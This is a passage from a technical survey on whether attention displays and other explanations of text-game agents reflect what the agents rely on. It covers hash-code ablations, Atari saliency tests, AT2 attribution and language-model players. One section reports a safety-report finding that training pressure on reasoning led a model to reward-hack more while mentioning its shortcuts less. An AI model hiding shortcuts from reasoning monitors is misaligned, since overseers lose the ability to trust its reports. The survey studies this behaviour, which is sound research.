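| ludicorp | 12.7 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 150 |
| omniquest | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 50 |
| pentari | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 | 37.2 | 70 |
| zork1 | 39.4 | 29 | 35.5 | 43.1 | 350 |
| zork3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 7 |
| Average share of maximum | 21% | 12% | 25% | 23% | |

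The codes did worse than words in one game, equally well in six and better in five. Their average was higher mostly because of "pentari", so the safest reading is that they did about as well as words.

The location-only agents did much worse, although they could still read their commands. Their best single scores averaged 35 per cent of the maximum, close to DRRN's 38 per cent, but they could not reach those scores reliably. Telling situations apart evidently helped these agents more than meaningful words did.

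### How codes can be enough

The games run the same way every time, so an agent can learn by recognising texts it has seen before. Suppose the forest path has code A and the tree with the egg has code B. The first time the agent happens to choose the code for "take egg" at B, it earns 5 points, and training raises the Q-value of that pair towards 5. If γ is 0.9 and we ignore later rewards, the Q-value of "up" at A then rises towards 0 + 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. The agent now climbs the tree and takes the egg without any information about what an egg is. The list of valid actions also helps by leaving only a few commands to try.

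Yao and colleagues tested whether this depended on the games being predictable. They varied the random seed between episodes, which makes the thief in *Zork I* appear at different times and occasionally changes the wording of the text. With one run per game, the ordinary agent, HASH and INV-DY all averaged about 17 per cent. Memorising the texts still worked as well as reading them, perhaps because most of them recurred.

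In *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) found limits to what codes can do. They point out that HASH gave the feedback, the inventory and the room description separate codes. In a game with 20 room descriptions, 10 inventories and 5 kinds of feedback, the agent would have to recognise 35 separate codes, compared with up to 1,000 if each combination had its own code. With separate codes, what the agent learns about carrying a lantern can also help in a room it has not entered with the lantern.

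Gu and colleagues tested the single code on six games, using Jericho's record of the true game state. With this code and no text encoders, the agent collected 22 per cent of the available points on average and scored 6.25 in "zork1". HASH averaged 34 per cent on the same games. Adding the ordinary text encoders back raised the agent's average to 37 per cent and its "zork1" score to 53.6. Knowing exactly which state the game is in therefore helps the agent less than knowing which states resemble one another. Text and codes for separate components provide different kinds of resemblance.

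### What the agent need not have read

Many explanations of text-game agents assume that the agent read the words. Xu and colleagues assumed this when they pointed to the word "implement" in three of the texts. The results with codes show that a good score is no evidence for that assumption. An agent could give the room description a high weight because the description's vector identifies the souvenir stand, where the command has earned a reward before, and it could respond the same way if the text were a serial number.

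Suppose someone trained an agent with SHA-KG's attention over four texts but replaced each text's vector with a code. The softmax would still produce weights, and a display could still show a large weight beside the paragraph about candy bars. Readers would naturally connect that weight with the paragraph's words, although the network had received none of them.

This doesn't show that SHA-KG ignores words. As in the ablations, the variant is a new agent, and an agent trained on text may still depend on particular words. DRRN also has no graph, whereas the software that builds SHA-KG's graph needs real sentences, because it can't extract (you, have, sword) from a code. Words therefore affect SHA-KG's commands at least through the graph mask, regardless of its attention weights.

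Yao and colleagues plotted the *Zork I* vectors of DRRN, the agent that learned from text, so that similar ones appeared close together. Familiar states from the early game lay apart from later ones the agent had never reached, even when both were in the living room. They also froze the text encoders from *Zork I* and trained only the rest of the network on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. DRRN's encoders scored lower there than random codes, which scored about 0.3 out of 7. Both results suggest that DRRN's encoders had specialised in the rewards of one game and retained little general meaning.

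### A task that requires the text

The remedy, INV-DY, makes the encoders keep more information. Another network has to predict the command's wording from the vectors for the texts before and after it. The agent also has to reconstruct each command from the command's own vector, and it earns an extra reward for going where its guesses are still poor.

INV-DY scored higher than the ordinary agent in seven games and lower in one, but the average rose only from 21 to 23 per cent. The clearest gain was in the best scores it found while exploring. In *Zork I*, its three runs reached 54, 94 and 113, while no run of any other version got past 55. The extra reward for exploration could have produced much of this gain by itself, and Yao and colleagues did not test INV-DY's parts separately.

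The transfer to *Zork III* is better evidence that the encoders learned something about language. Agents that started with INV-DY's encoders scored about 1, while agents trained on that game from scratch for ten times as long scored about 0.4. However, the maximum score is 7, and the two games resemble each other more than any other pair in the collection.

Starting with a pre-trained language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that training such models on a game's rewards made them lose associations between words, and that agents that kept the model fixed scored higher.

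### Forty-six claims about heat maps

Agents that play Atari games receive images, and researchers often explain these agents with saliency maps, which are heat maps that mark the important parts of the screen. They can make one by calculating how sensitive the output is to each pixel (a Jacobian map), blurring one small area at a time and recording the change in the output (a perturbation map), hiding whole objects, or displaying attention weights.

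Atrey and colleagues went through 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that used such maps as evidence:

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with an experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Hidden objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Blurring (perturbation) | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Pixel sensitivity (Jacobian) | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| All types | 46 | 40 | 3 |

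Some claims would be difficult to test, such as that an agent in a submarine game noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, or that a racing agent was celebrating in advance. Annasamy and Sycara made one of the few claims that were tested. They suspected from their maps that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it.

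Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form: a certain thing is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. This form makes clear that the map shows only the first part.

### Editing the game instead of the picture

To test claims in this form, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. They distinguish three kinds of edit, which all have counterparts in a text game:

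- A distortion changes the picture but not the game. Deleting the egg from the room description while it remains in the nest would be an example. The agent then receives a combination of inputs that the game would never produce.
- A semantics-preserving edit changes the game but keeps the idea under test, such as moving the egg from the nest to a nearby branch when the claim is about treasure within reach.
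- A "fat-hand" edit changes more than the experimenter intended. Having the player take the egg does remove it from the tree, but it also adds the egg to the inventory and raises the score by 5.

Editing the game keeps the room description, the feedback and the graph consistent with one another, because the game and the usual software still produce them. But such an edit can't show which of those inputs the agent got a changed fact from.

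Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar and tested three hypotheses. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall, and saliency maps light up there. Many people have taken this to mean that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient to the left and more salient to the right. The original pattern also disappeared when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The claim therefore doesn't hold in general. The agent might still aim at a tunnel in its usual place, since the test measured the maps and not where the agent sent the ball.

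Amidar is a maze game in which enemies chase the player. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero from time to time, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it, or counting down from 3,000. Under every edit the agent earned less, usually because it died early. The displayed score therefore did affect its play, as the maps had suggested. But the maps looked much the same whether the edit did a lot of damage or a little. For maps made by hiding objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience was between 0.04 and 0.27. (The paper describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but by the p-values in its appendix three of the four are significant. They are weak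 either way.)

SHA-KG may depend on its unweighted score input in the same way. An experimenter could test this by changing the score while keeping the texts and the graph fixed.

Atrey and colleagues' third hypothesis was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, which had seemed brighter in the maps. Over 1,000 frames of play, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its salience in the object-hiding maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies, with no consistent direction. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer and farther away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04. In the blur maps, nearer enemies did tend to be slightly more salient during ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, but this tendency mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. The impression that nearby enemies were brighter had come partly from how viewers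 read the maps and partly from other things that changed along with distance.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but not for explaining it. They tested one type of agent on two games and did not test attention maps, so their results don't show how often attention displays fail. They also warn that repeated edits work poorly on agents with memory. This would apply to SHA-KG if its encoders carry information from one step to the next, because the egg could remain in the encoder's state after it is removed from the current text.

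### The two vision studies behind SHA-KG's defence

Xu and colleagues defended their display by pointing to work on vision, citing two studies of Atari agents. Fourteen of the 46 claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey come from these two studies, and the survey lists none of the 14 as tested by experiment. But both studies also ran other tests, which provide stronger evidence than the pictures.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, do not display attention weights at all. Their method blurs the screen around one point, runs the agent again, and computes

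saliency = ½ × (sum of squared changes in the action scores before the softmax)

They repeat this across the screen, so each bright spot, unlike SHA-KG's bars, records the result of a small change to the input.

To validate the method, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen whose brightness revealed the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random values there. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart just by watching them play, but in all three games the maps clearly showed which agents used the hints. They also showed videos of both kinds to 31 students. Without the maps, 35.5 per cent of the students picked the control agent as the more robust one, compared with 58.1 per cent with the maps.

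Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, do use attention, but their design differs from SHA-KG's. Their network divides the screen into a 27-by-20 grid, and four sets of attention weights each produce one weighted sum. The current image can affect the decision only through these sums. The network also passes on its queries, but it computes them from its memory of earlier steps, before it processes the new image. SHA-KG's query, by contrast, already contains facts from the current text.

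Mott and colleagues tested their attention maps in three ways. First, they pasted an extra fish into the image of Seaquest, where and when none appears in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish was only a picture, the shot did not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. The agent therefore responded to the fish, but an agent without attention might have done so too. Second, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero. Across four games, the agent kept between 88 and 116 per cent of its score, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 points, so it did not need the dark areas of the map. Third, they compared the attention maps with blur maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method and found that the two corresponded well. They add that the attention maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story" of a decision.

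The appeal to vision therefore gives SHA-KG little support. One of the cited methods measures the effects of changing inputs, and the other is part of an agent that receives image information only through attention. Confidence in both comes from tests that Xu and colleagues did not report for their own agent, and other claims based on similar maps of Atari agents failed when tested.

### Newer edits to Atari games

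A map can highlight the right object and still mislead people about its role. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in Pong. The opponent's paddle moves up and down with the ball, and agents learn to use the paddle's position to estimate where the ball is. Maps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would suppose that the agent follows the ball itself. Blüml and colleagues break the link between paddle and ball by overwriting the opponent's position in the game's memory, so that the paddle stands still while the ball approaches the agent. Agents then play worse, though the ball is as visible as before. This is the problem Jacovi and Goldberg described with aligned faithfulness, because the highlighted paddle did matter, but not for the reason people assume when they see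 the map.

The Pong edit comes from HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of Atari games. Most make a game simpler, for example by stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. When about 130 people each practised one original game and then played a variation, their average scores rose in 13 of 15 games. Agents usually got worse, and even IMPALA, one of the better agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. A drop like this shows that the agent depended on something the edit changed, but only a narrow edit like the one in Pong identifies what it was.

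Other recent studies refine the choice of edits:

- *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) separates changes in how objects look from changes in how they behave. Agents that received only the outlines of objects coped well with new colours, and one version of this input partly reduced the shortcut in Pong.
- *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* changes the colour of Breakout's bricks in one test and the score display and upper wall in another. Both edits affect a similar number of pixels, so a larger drop in one isn't simply due to a larger edit.
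- *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes edits that should make no difference, such as shuffling the order in which the agent receives the list of objects. For a text game, an experimenter could do the same with the facts in the graph.
- *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves the screen alone and edits an agent's internal state in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It adds the network's own pattern for "never go here" along a short route, to test whether the pattern acts as a plan.

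### Scrambling the words for a trained language model

Later tests of language models also change the wording, as Yao and colleagues did with their codes. These models are trained on a great deal of text before they play, so experimenters can change the wording without training a new agent. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing reliance directly. It holds the game state fixed, relabels the actions or translates the game into German, and measures how much each action's probability changes.

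*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tests models on a version of tic-tac-toe whose rules and text look different. Every position has an exact counterpart in the ordinary game, so a model that depends on memorised positions should play noticeably worse in the altered version. The comparison only works if the model doesn't recognise the game, so the experimenters also count how often summaries of its reasoning name tic-tac-toe. *TextAtari* (2025) likewise compares ordinary descriptions of Atari games with versions that leave only positions and numbers.

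For such models, however, the replacement words can themselves affect the results. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) rewrote the rules of 35 games with placeholders, random strings or unrelated dictionary words. Dictionary words hurt performance most, apparently because their usual meanings conflicted with the rules. In *Lomekwi* (2026), pronounceable nonsense words led Claude Opus to invent a fantasy game around them, including a "rune-sphere" that did not exist. With random strings, it solved none of 40 episodes because it could not handle the strings reliably. Single letters worked best. A lower score after scrambling can therefore mean that the model relied on the original words, that the new ones misled it, or that it had trouble copying them. DRRN did not have these problems with its codes because it learned them from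 the start and had no earlier knowledge that they could disrupt.

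## Language models as text-game players

A large language model plays a text game by continuing a transcript. Software adds each new piece of game text and each command to the transcript, and the model reads all of it and writes the next command. The network has no separate inventory encoder and no sub-graphs, so nothing in it corresponds to SHA-KG's eight bars. The model also has knowledge from its training text, which may include solutions to the game.

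### How well they play

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 Infocom games, including *Zork I*, through Jericho. Each model had 500 steps per game and could return to any earlier position. Phan and colleagues marked the checkpoints a player has to pass to finish each game and recorded the largest share that the model reached. They did not use the games' points, which often reward exploration more than progress. In a second condition, the models also received the original hint booklets, which give graded and often cryptic hints.

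| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Progress with hints (%) | Games finished with hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 15.1 | 29.8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 0 |

No model finished a game without hints. Another 300 steps raised GPT-5's progress without hints only to 41.2 per cent.

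These figures are from 2025, and newer models play much better. The LessWrong forum post *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports that Claude Opus 5 solved a home-made adventure that earlier models had failed to solve. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game drawn in text characters, on its third attempt. The model wrote the software that connected it to the game, kept notes in files and could consult the game's source code.

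For the games that SHA-KG played, Wizwand's *Text-based Game Playing on Jericho* lists results from May 2026. The best overall are those of APEX, which appears there beside methods that let a language model improve over repeated attempts:

| Game | SHA-KG (2020) | APEX (2026) | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zork1 | 34.5 | 73 | 350 |
| zork3 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 7 |
| ludicorp | 17.8 | 58.8 | 150 |
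| balances | 10.0 | 23 | 51 |
| detective | 308.0 | 322 | 360 |
| ztuu | 25.2 | 29 | 100 |
| pentari | 51.3 | 46 | 70 |

APEX had 50 episodes per game, while SHA-KG trained for a million steps. (Another collection of test games, *TALES* (2025), short for Text Adventure Learning Environment Suite, appeared shortly before TextQuests.)

Explanations are more useful when an agent plays well, because its moves more often have a sensible reason behind them. But a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that solutions to old games are online. A model trained on a walkthrough of *Zork I* could enter "take egg" in the tree without relying on the description of the nest. The solution would be stored in its parameters, and attention weights over the transcript would not reveal it.

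### Why there is no single attention display

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with openly available parameters, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each. A head is one copy of the attention procedure with its own learned numbers. Whenever the model produces a token (a word or part of a word), each of the 1,024 heads distributes a total weight of 1 over all the tokens so far. The transcripts in TextQuests could exceed 100,000 tokens. At that length, the model computes about 102 million attention weights to produce a single token of a command, compared with SHA-KG's 600 for a whole command.

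*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed attention heads one at a time from models that answer questions about images. For most examples, no single removal changed the output much, which suggests that many heads carry the information together. The paper's method removes a large share of the heads at once, so that the remaining ones can't compensate as easily.

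The layers also move information between tokens, much as graph attention networks mix the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Suppose the player took the egg long ago, so the transcript contains "take egg" followed by "Taken." In an early layer, the vector for "Taken" picks up information about the egg. When the model is about to write "put egg in case", a later layer may get that information from "Taken" instead of "egg". A picture of the later layer would then highlight "Taken", which on its face has nothing to do with eggs. (The weights also leave something out. Each layer adds the result of its attention to the vector the token already had, and no attention weight multiplies that vector. SHA-KG's query bypasses the weights in much the same way.)

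Displaying the early layers as well would only partly show how the model processed the text, because a token's vector depends on the tokens before it and never on later ones. The vectors for the text at step 3 are therefore the same at step 300, which is why Phan and colleagues could reuse stored results for over 95 per cent of the tokens in most of their runs. The attention weights computed when the model first processed that text are also the same for every later command, so they can't explain why the model chose one command over another.

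Some tokens, often including the first, attract large attention weights but contribute little. Softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is useful to that head. Every later token can attend to the first token, so the excess weight can go there, and a model can learn to give that token a short vector so that it adds little to the weighted sum. Kobayashi and colleagues found this combination of large weights and short vectors for BERT's separator token.

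Averaging over heads makes the problem worse. If 700 of the 1,024 heads put 0.9 of their weight on the first token, that token's average is at least 0.61. The instructions in TextQuests begin "You are a text-based game player", so the averaged weights might make the word "You" look like the main reason the model took the egg. Leaving out the first token only partly solves this, since full stops and line breaks can attract weight in the same way.

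Companies that offer closed models, such as GPT-5, do not normally give outsiders access to the attention weights. Independent researchers can examine attention weights in open models, but the best open model in TextQuests made less than half of GPT-5's progress.

### Learning how far to trust each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, accept that only some heads are informative about what a model relies on, and measure which ones. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), learns a coefficient for each head from experiments that remove parts of the input and record how the probability of the model's output changes. This matches the meaning of reliance used for the game agents, with removal as the change to the input.

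The parts of the input, called sources, can be single tokens, sentences or longer passages. For each head h, let Aₕ(s) be its total weight on the tokens of source s, averaged over the tokens of the output. With n heads, the source's score is:

score(s) = θ₁A₁(s) + θ₂A₂(s) + … + θₙAₙ(s)

Each θ is the coefficient of one head, and training finds them as follows:

1. Take an input and the output that the model wrote for it. Remove each source with a probability of one half, by hiding its tokens from all heads in all layers.
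2. Compute the probability p that the model now gives to its original output, and convert it to ln[p/(1 − p)].
3. Add up the scores of the sources that remain. This sum is the prediction.
4. Repeat with other random removals, and adjust the coefficients so that the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured values.

Here is an invented case with two heads and three sources, for the command "take egg". Head A has a coefficient of 2 and head B one of 0.1:

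| Source | Weight, head A | Weight, head B | Plain average | AT2 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.290 |
| Sentence about the egg | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 1.405 |
| Inventory | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.405 |

The plain average ranks the instructions first because head B puts almost all its weight on them. AT2 was fitted to earlier removals, in which head B's weights predicted little, so it ranks the egg sentence first. It predicts 2.10 for the full input, 1.81 without the instructions and about 0.70 without the egg sentence.

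These scores have no unit because training rewards correlation, which stays the same if all the predicted scores for one example double or rise by the same amount. The scores can therefore rank the sources of one command, but a score of 1.4 at one step and 0.7 at another doesn't mean the first source mattered twice as much.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained the coefficients on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. They then tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of several datasets. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news and answered questions about documents. The team used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, to test tracing answers back to that reasoning. They judged AT2 by how far the output's log-probability fell after they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and by the rank correlation between predicted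 and measured effects over random removals.

On both measures, AT2 consistently beat plain averages of attention and gradients, though gradients had often outperformed attention in Serrano and Smith's classifiers. It did about as well as a much slower method that fits new scores for each example by removing many different parts of the input. Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of a single run of the model, while the slower method needed at least 32 runs for similar quality.

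In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game, which mentions his kicks of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly these numbers, while heads in layers 6 and 25 gave high weights to unrelated words. The plain average of the attention weights was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and the slower method both gave their highest scores to words connected with the answer.

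Attention weights in language models contain information about what the models rely on, but only the removals show which heads' weights reflect it. The heads with large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of the other two models, so the coefficients have to be fitted separately for each model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two weaknesses. AT2 adds up separate effects, so it can't represent sources that matter only in combination. The model also attends to text relevant to all its likely outputs, not just the one it wrote. If a model in the tree gives "take egg" a probability of 0.5 and "down" 0.4, it will probably attend to the text about both the egg and the path below. The scores for "take egg" may then include text that mattered only for "down".

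A third limit is that the formula uses only the weights with which the output tokens attend to the input. Hiding "egg" from every layer also removes the copy of its information in "Taken", so the measured effect includes that copy. But the formula would still assign the weight on that copy to "Taken", so its score for "egg" could be too low.

### What a game transcript would require

The tests of AT2 used documents, questions and reasoning, but no games. Researchers could apply it to an open model's game transcript, though such transcripts have some awkward properties.

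Transcript length is the most obvious difficulty. With transcripts of 100,000 tokens, 64,000 removal runs would process 6.4 billion tokens, about 14 times as many as the model o3 processed while playing all 25 TextQuests games without hints. For nearly all of those tokens, o3 reused stored results. The removal runs could not reuse results this way, because hiding an early sentence changes the vectors of every token after it.

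An experimenter could avoid much of this work by training the coefficients on short documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task being tested. But the prompts in that collection were at most 10,000 characters long, so the experimenter would have to check the coefficients with new removals on real game transcripts.

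Repetition is harder to deal with. Suppose a command needs one fact, which appears n times in the transcript, and any single mention is enough. A random removal deletes all n mentions with probability 1/2ⁿ. For two mentions this is 1/4, so 32 removals will almost certainly reveal that the fact matters, and scoring each mention separately would give each about half the credit. Deleting one mention at a time would miss the effect completely. For ten mentions the probability is 1/1,024, so there is only about a 3 per cent chance that any of the 32 removals deletes them all. If none does, the fact will appear to hardly matter. This could easily happen with a room the player has visited ten times. Treating each fact as one source, and removing all of its mentions together, solves the problem.

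The experimenter also has to decide which output to explain. In TextQuests, the model writes a short reason before each command. If the reason ends with "so I should take the egg", the command will depend almost entirely on that sentence, and the scores for the rest of the transcript will be close to zero. Those scores would be correct but unhelpful, so a second analysis would have to trace the reason back to the game's text.

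### A graph outside the network

Some language-model players keep a knowledge graph as an external memory, so they don't have to read the full transcript at every step. In *AriGraph* (2024), the agent extracts triples from each observation and adds them to a graph. It also stores each observation as a node linked to every triple extracted from it. If step 41 describes an egg in a nest, the graph gains (egg, in, nest) and a link from that triple to the text of step 41. The model isn't given the game's rewards, so it can't use them to recognise its place in the game, as SHA-KG might use the score.

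A language-model agent that retrieves triples from an external store can log which ones it put in the prompt for each command. This log is more exact than an attention display, because a triple was either in the prompt or not. It is particularly informative about absent facts, because a triple left in the store has no route to the decision, whereas in SHA-KG every fact in the full graph could reach the decision through the unweighted query. For example, if nothing in the prompt mentions where a key is, the model must have guessed its location or known it from training.

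The links to observations also help find the source of errors. HEX-RL's explanation for "open bottle" included the false statement that the player had the bottle. With AriGraph's links, a developer could trace a false triple to the text the agent extracted it from and check whether the text or the extraction was wrong.

For facts that are in the prompt, however, the log shows only that the model had access to them. Phan and colleagues give two examples of models that had a fact available and failed to use it. In *Zork I*, models dropped a matchbook in one room and later said it was in another, although the transcript included the correct room. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, though they only needed to reverse the directions they had followed up. In either case, a retrieval log would have listed the information the model needed, even though its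 command was wrong.

The opposite mistake, assuming the model relied on a triple because it fits the command, is harder to notice. Suppose the logged prompt contains (egg, in, nest) and the model enters "take egg". The current room description also mentions the egg, and the model may have learned the solution from a walkthrough. To test whether it relied on the triple, an experimenter could delete that line from the prompt and recompute the command's probability. This is much easier than editing SHA-KG's graph, because the line is ordinary text.

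### Reasons in the model's own words

The most readable explanation of a language model's command is the one the model writes itself. TextQuests requires one every turn, in a "reasoning" field that comes before the command. Because the model writes the reason first, the reason can influence the command, whereas a display of attention weights drawn afterwards cannot. But the model may also produce a longer stretch of private "thinking" before both. Phan and colleagues leave this thinking out of the transcript so that decisions rest on the "explicit plan". This stops it from influencing later turns, but it can still influence the current command. The short reason may therefore be only a summary of the thinking, or may omit the part that mattered.

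Google's recent *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for such omissions in reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

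If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to 46. So someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline. Training against the visible sign of a behaviour also made the sign less reliable in Pruthi and colleagues' work on attention, where a penalty removed nearly all the weight from gender words but the classifiers kept using them.

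The figures come from one small training run with direct pressure on the reasoning, so they don't measure how often a language model leaves something out when it explains a move in *Zork I*. Even the 11.2 per cent at the start applies to shortcuts, which are easier to identify than the real reason for taking an egg. A model that remembers a walkthrough may write that the egg looks valuable, and someone reading the transcript would have no reason to doubt that explanation.

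Written reasons are at least easy to change. An experimenter can replace "the egg looks valuable" with "the egg looks worthless", let the model continue, and see whether it still enters "take egg". AT2 can provide a first estimate with less compute, by treating each sentence of the reasoning as a source and estimating how much the command depends on it. Finding out what led the model to write the reason would require a different test, in which the experimenter changes the game's text and sees whether the model still writes the same reason.

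## Checks to run before trusting an attention explanation

The rest of this section uses an invented agent, built like SHA-KG, with invented figures. The agent has just climbed the tree in *Zork I*. The room description and the game feedback contain the same text about the egg, the inventory is empty, and the last action was "up". The agent gives "take egg" a probability of 0.62. Its attention display shows 0.90 for the room description and 0.06 for the feedback, so a reader would suppose that the agent chose the egg because of the room description.

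The table lists nine checks on an attention explanation in the order a researcher would run them, roughly from least to most compute. A "pass" is one computation of the agent's policy at one step.

| Check | Cost | Claim it can refute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise the weights in other ways | No passes, if the weights are saved | One text clearly had the most weight |
| Set all weights equal | One pass per step | The pattern of weights mattered |
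| Blank one text, then groups of texts | 15 passes per step | The agent needed the highlighted text |
| Remove a fact from the graph encoder and, separately, from the mask | Two passes per fact | The fact made the command more attractive |
| Put in real text from other states | One pass per replacement | The missing words caused the drop, not the blank |
| Edit the game | Programming for each edit, then new play | The agent responds to the egg wherever it is |
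| Retrain with other seeds | A full training run per seed | Agents trained this way share the pattern |
| Show people random triples | Another group of participants | People like the explanation because attention chose the facts |
| Ask people to predict commands | Two or more groups, often 100 people in all | The explanation helps people understand the agent |

Blanking every group of texts over a 100-step game takes 1,500 passes. Xu and colleagues trained each SHA-KG agent for a million steps, so this check needs well under one per cent of the computation used in a training run.

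### Other summaries and equal weights

Recomputing the display with a different summary of the attention weights takes minutes. In SHA-KG's log, this usually changed the size of the lead and occasionally changed which text led. If the bars of 0.90 and 0.06 come from summing each text's 25 largest weights and applying a softmax to the sums, the two sets of weights differ by only ln(0.90/0.06)/25, or about 0.11, on average. Even a ranking that holds under every summary describes only the weights and doesn't show why the agent chose its command.

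Next, the researcher sets every weight to 0.25 and recomputes the policy. If the probability of "take egg" only falls from 0.62 to 0.59, the pattern of weights had almost no effect on this command. The agent may still need the texts, though, because they all remain in the sum. A large change would show that the pattern mattered, but not which part of it.

### Removing one text, then several

Removal tests measure reliance directly. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets with evidence marked by people, gave the two standard measures their names. Let x be the agent's full input, R the highlighted part and p(a | x) the probability of command a:

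comprehensiveness(R) = p(a | x) − p(a | x without R)

sufficiency(R) = p(a | x) − p(a | only R)

High comprehensiveness supports an explanation because the command became less likely without R. A low sufficiency value also supports it, because R alone keeps the command's probability almost unchanged. Either value can be negative if removing text makes the command more likely.

Here are the results for the agent in the tree, with the graph and the mask held fixed:

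| Text | p with it blank | Comprehensiveness | p with only it kept | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room description | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Game feedback | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Inventory | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Last action | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Description and feedback | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

Blanking either the description or the feedback alone barely changes the probability, but blanking both lowers it by 0.51, ten times the sum of the two separate drops. This pattern shows that the agent needs at least one of the two copies and that either is enough.

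Testing groups takes little computation because keeping only R is the same as removing everything else. With four texts, the 15 possible removals give both measures for every group. The results have no sampling error, since the network computes the probabilities exactly. They may not hold at other steps, however, so the researcher should repeat the test at many of them.

Two details can spoil this check. First, if the software rebuilds the graph after both texts are blanked, the egg disappears from the graph and the mask, and the probability falls to 0 instead of 0.11. Second, comprehensiveness can't exceed the original probability. In the real log from Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, "take egg" had a probability of only about 0.003, so even complete reliance would have produced a tiny drop. Also reporting the ratio of the probabilities before and after blanking is safer. In the invented example,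 that ratio is 0.62 to 0.11, or about 5.6.

DeYoung and colleagues applied both measures to attention weights on single words. They removed (or kept) the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the results. For comparison, they used random rankings and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a text:

| Dataset | Compr., attention | Compr., random | Compr., LIME | Suff., attention | Suff., random |
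| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
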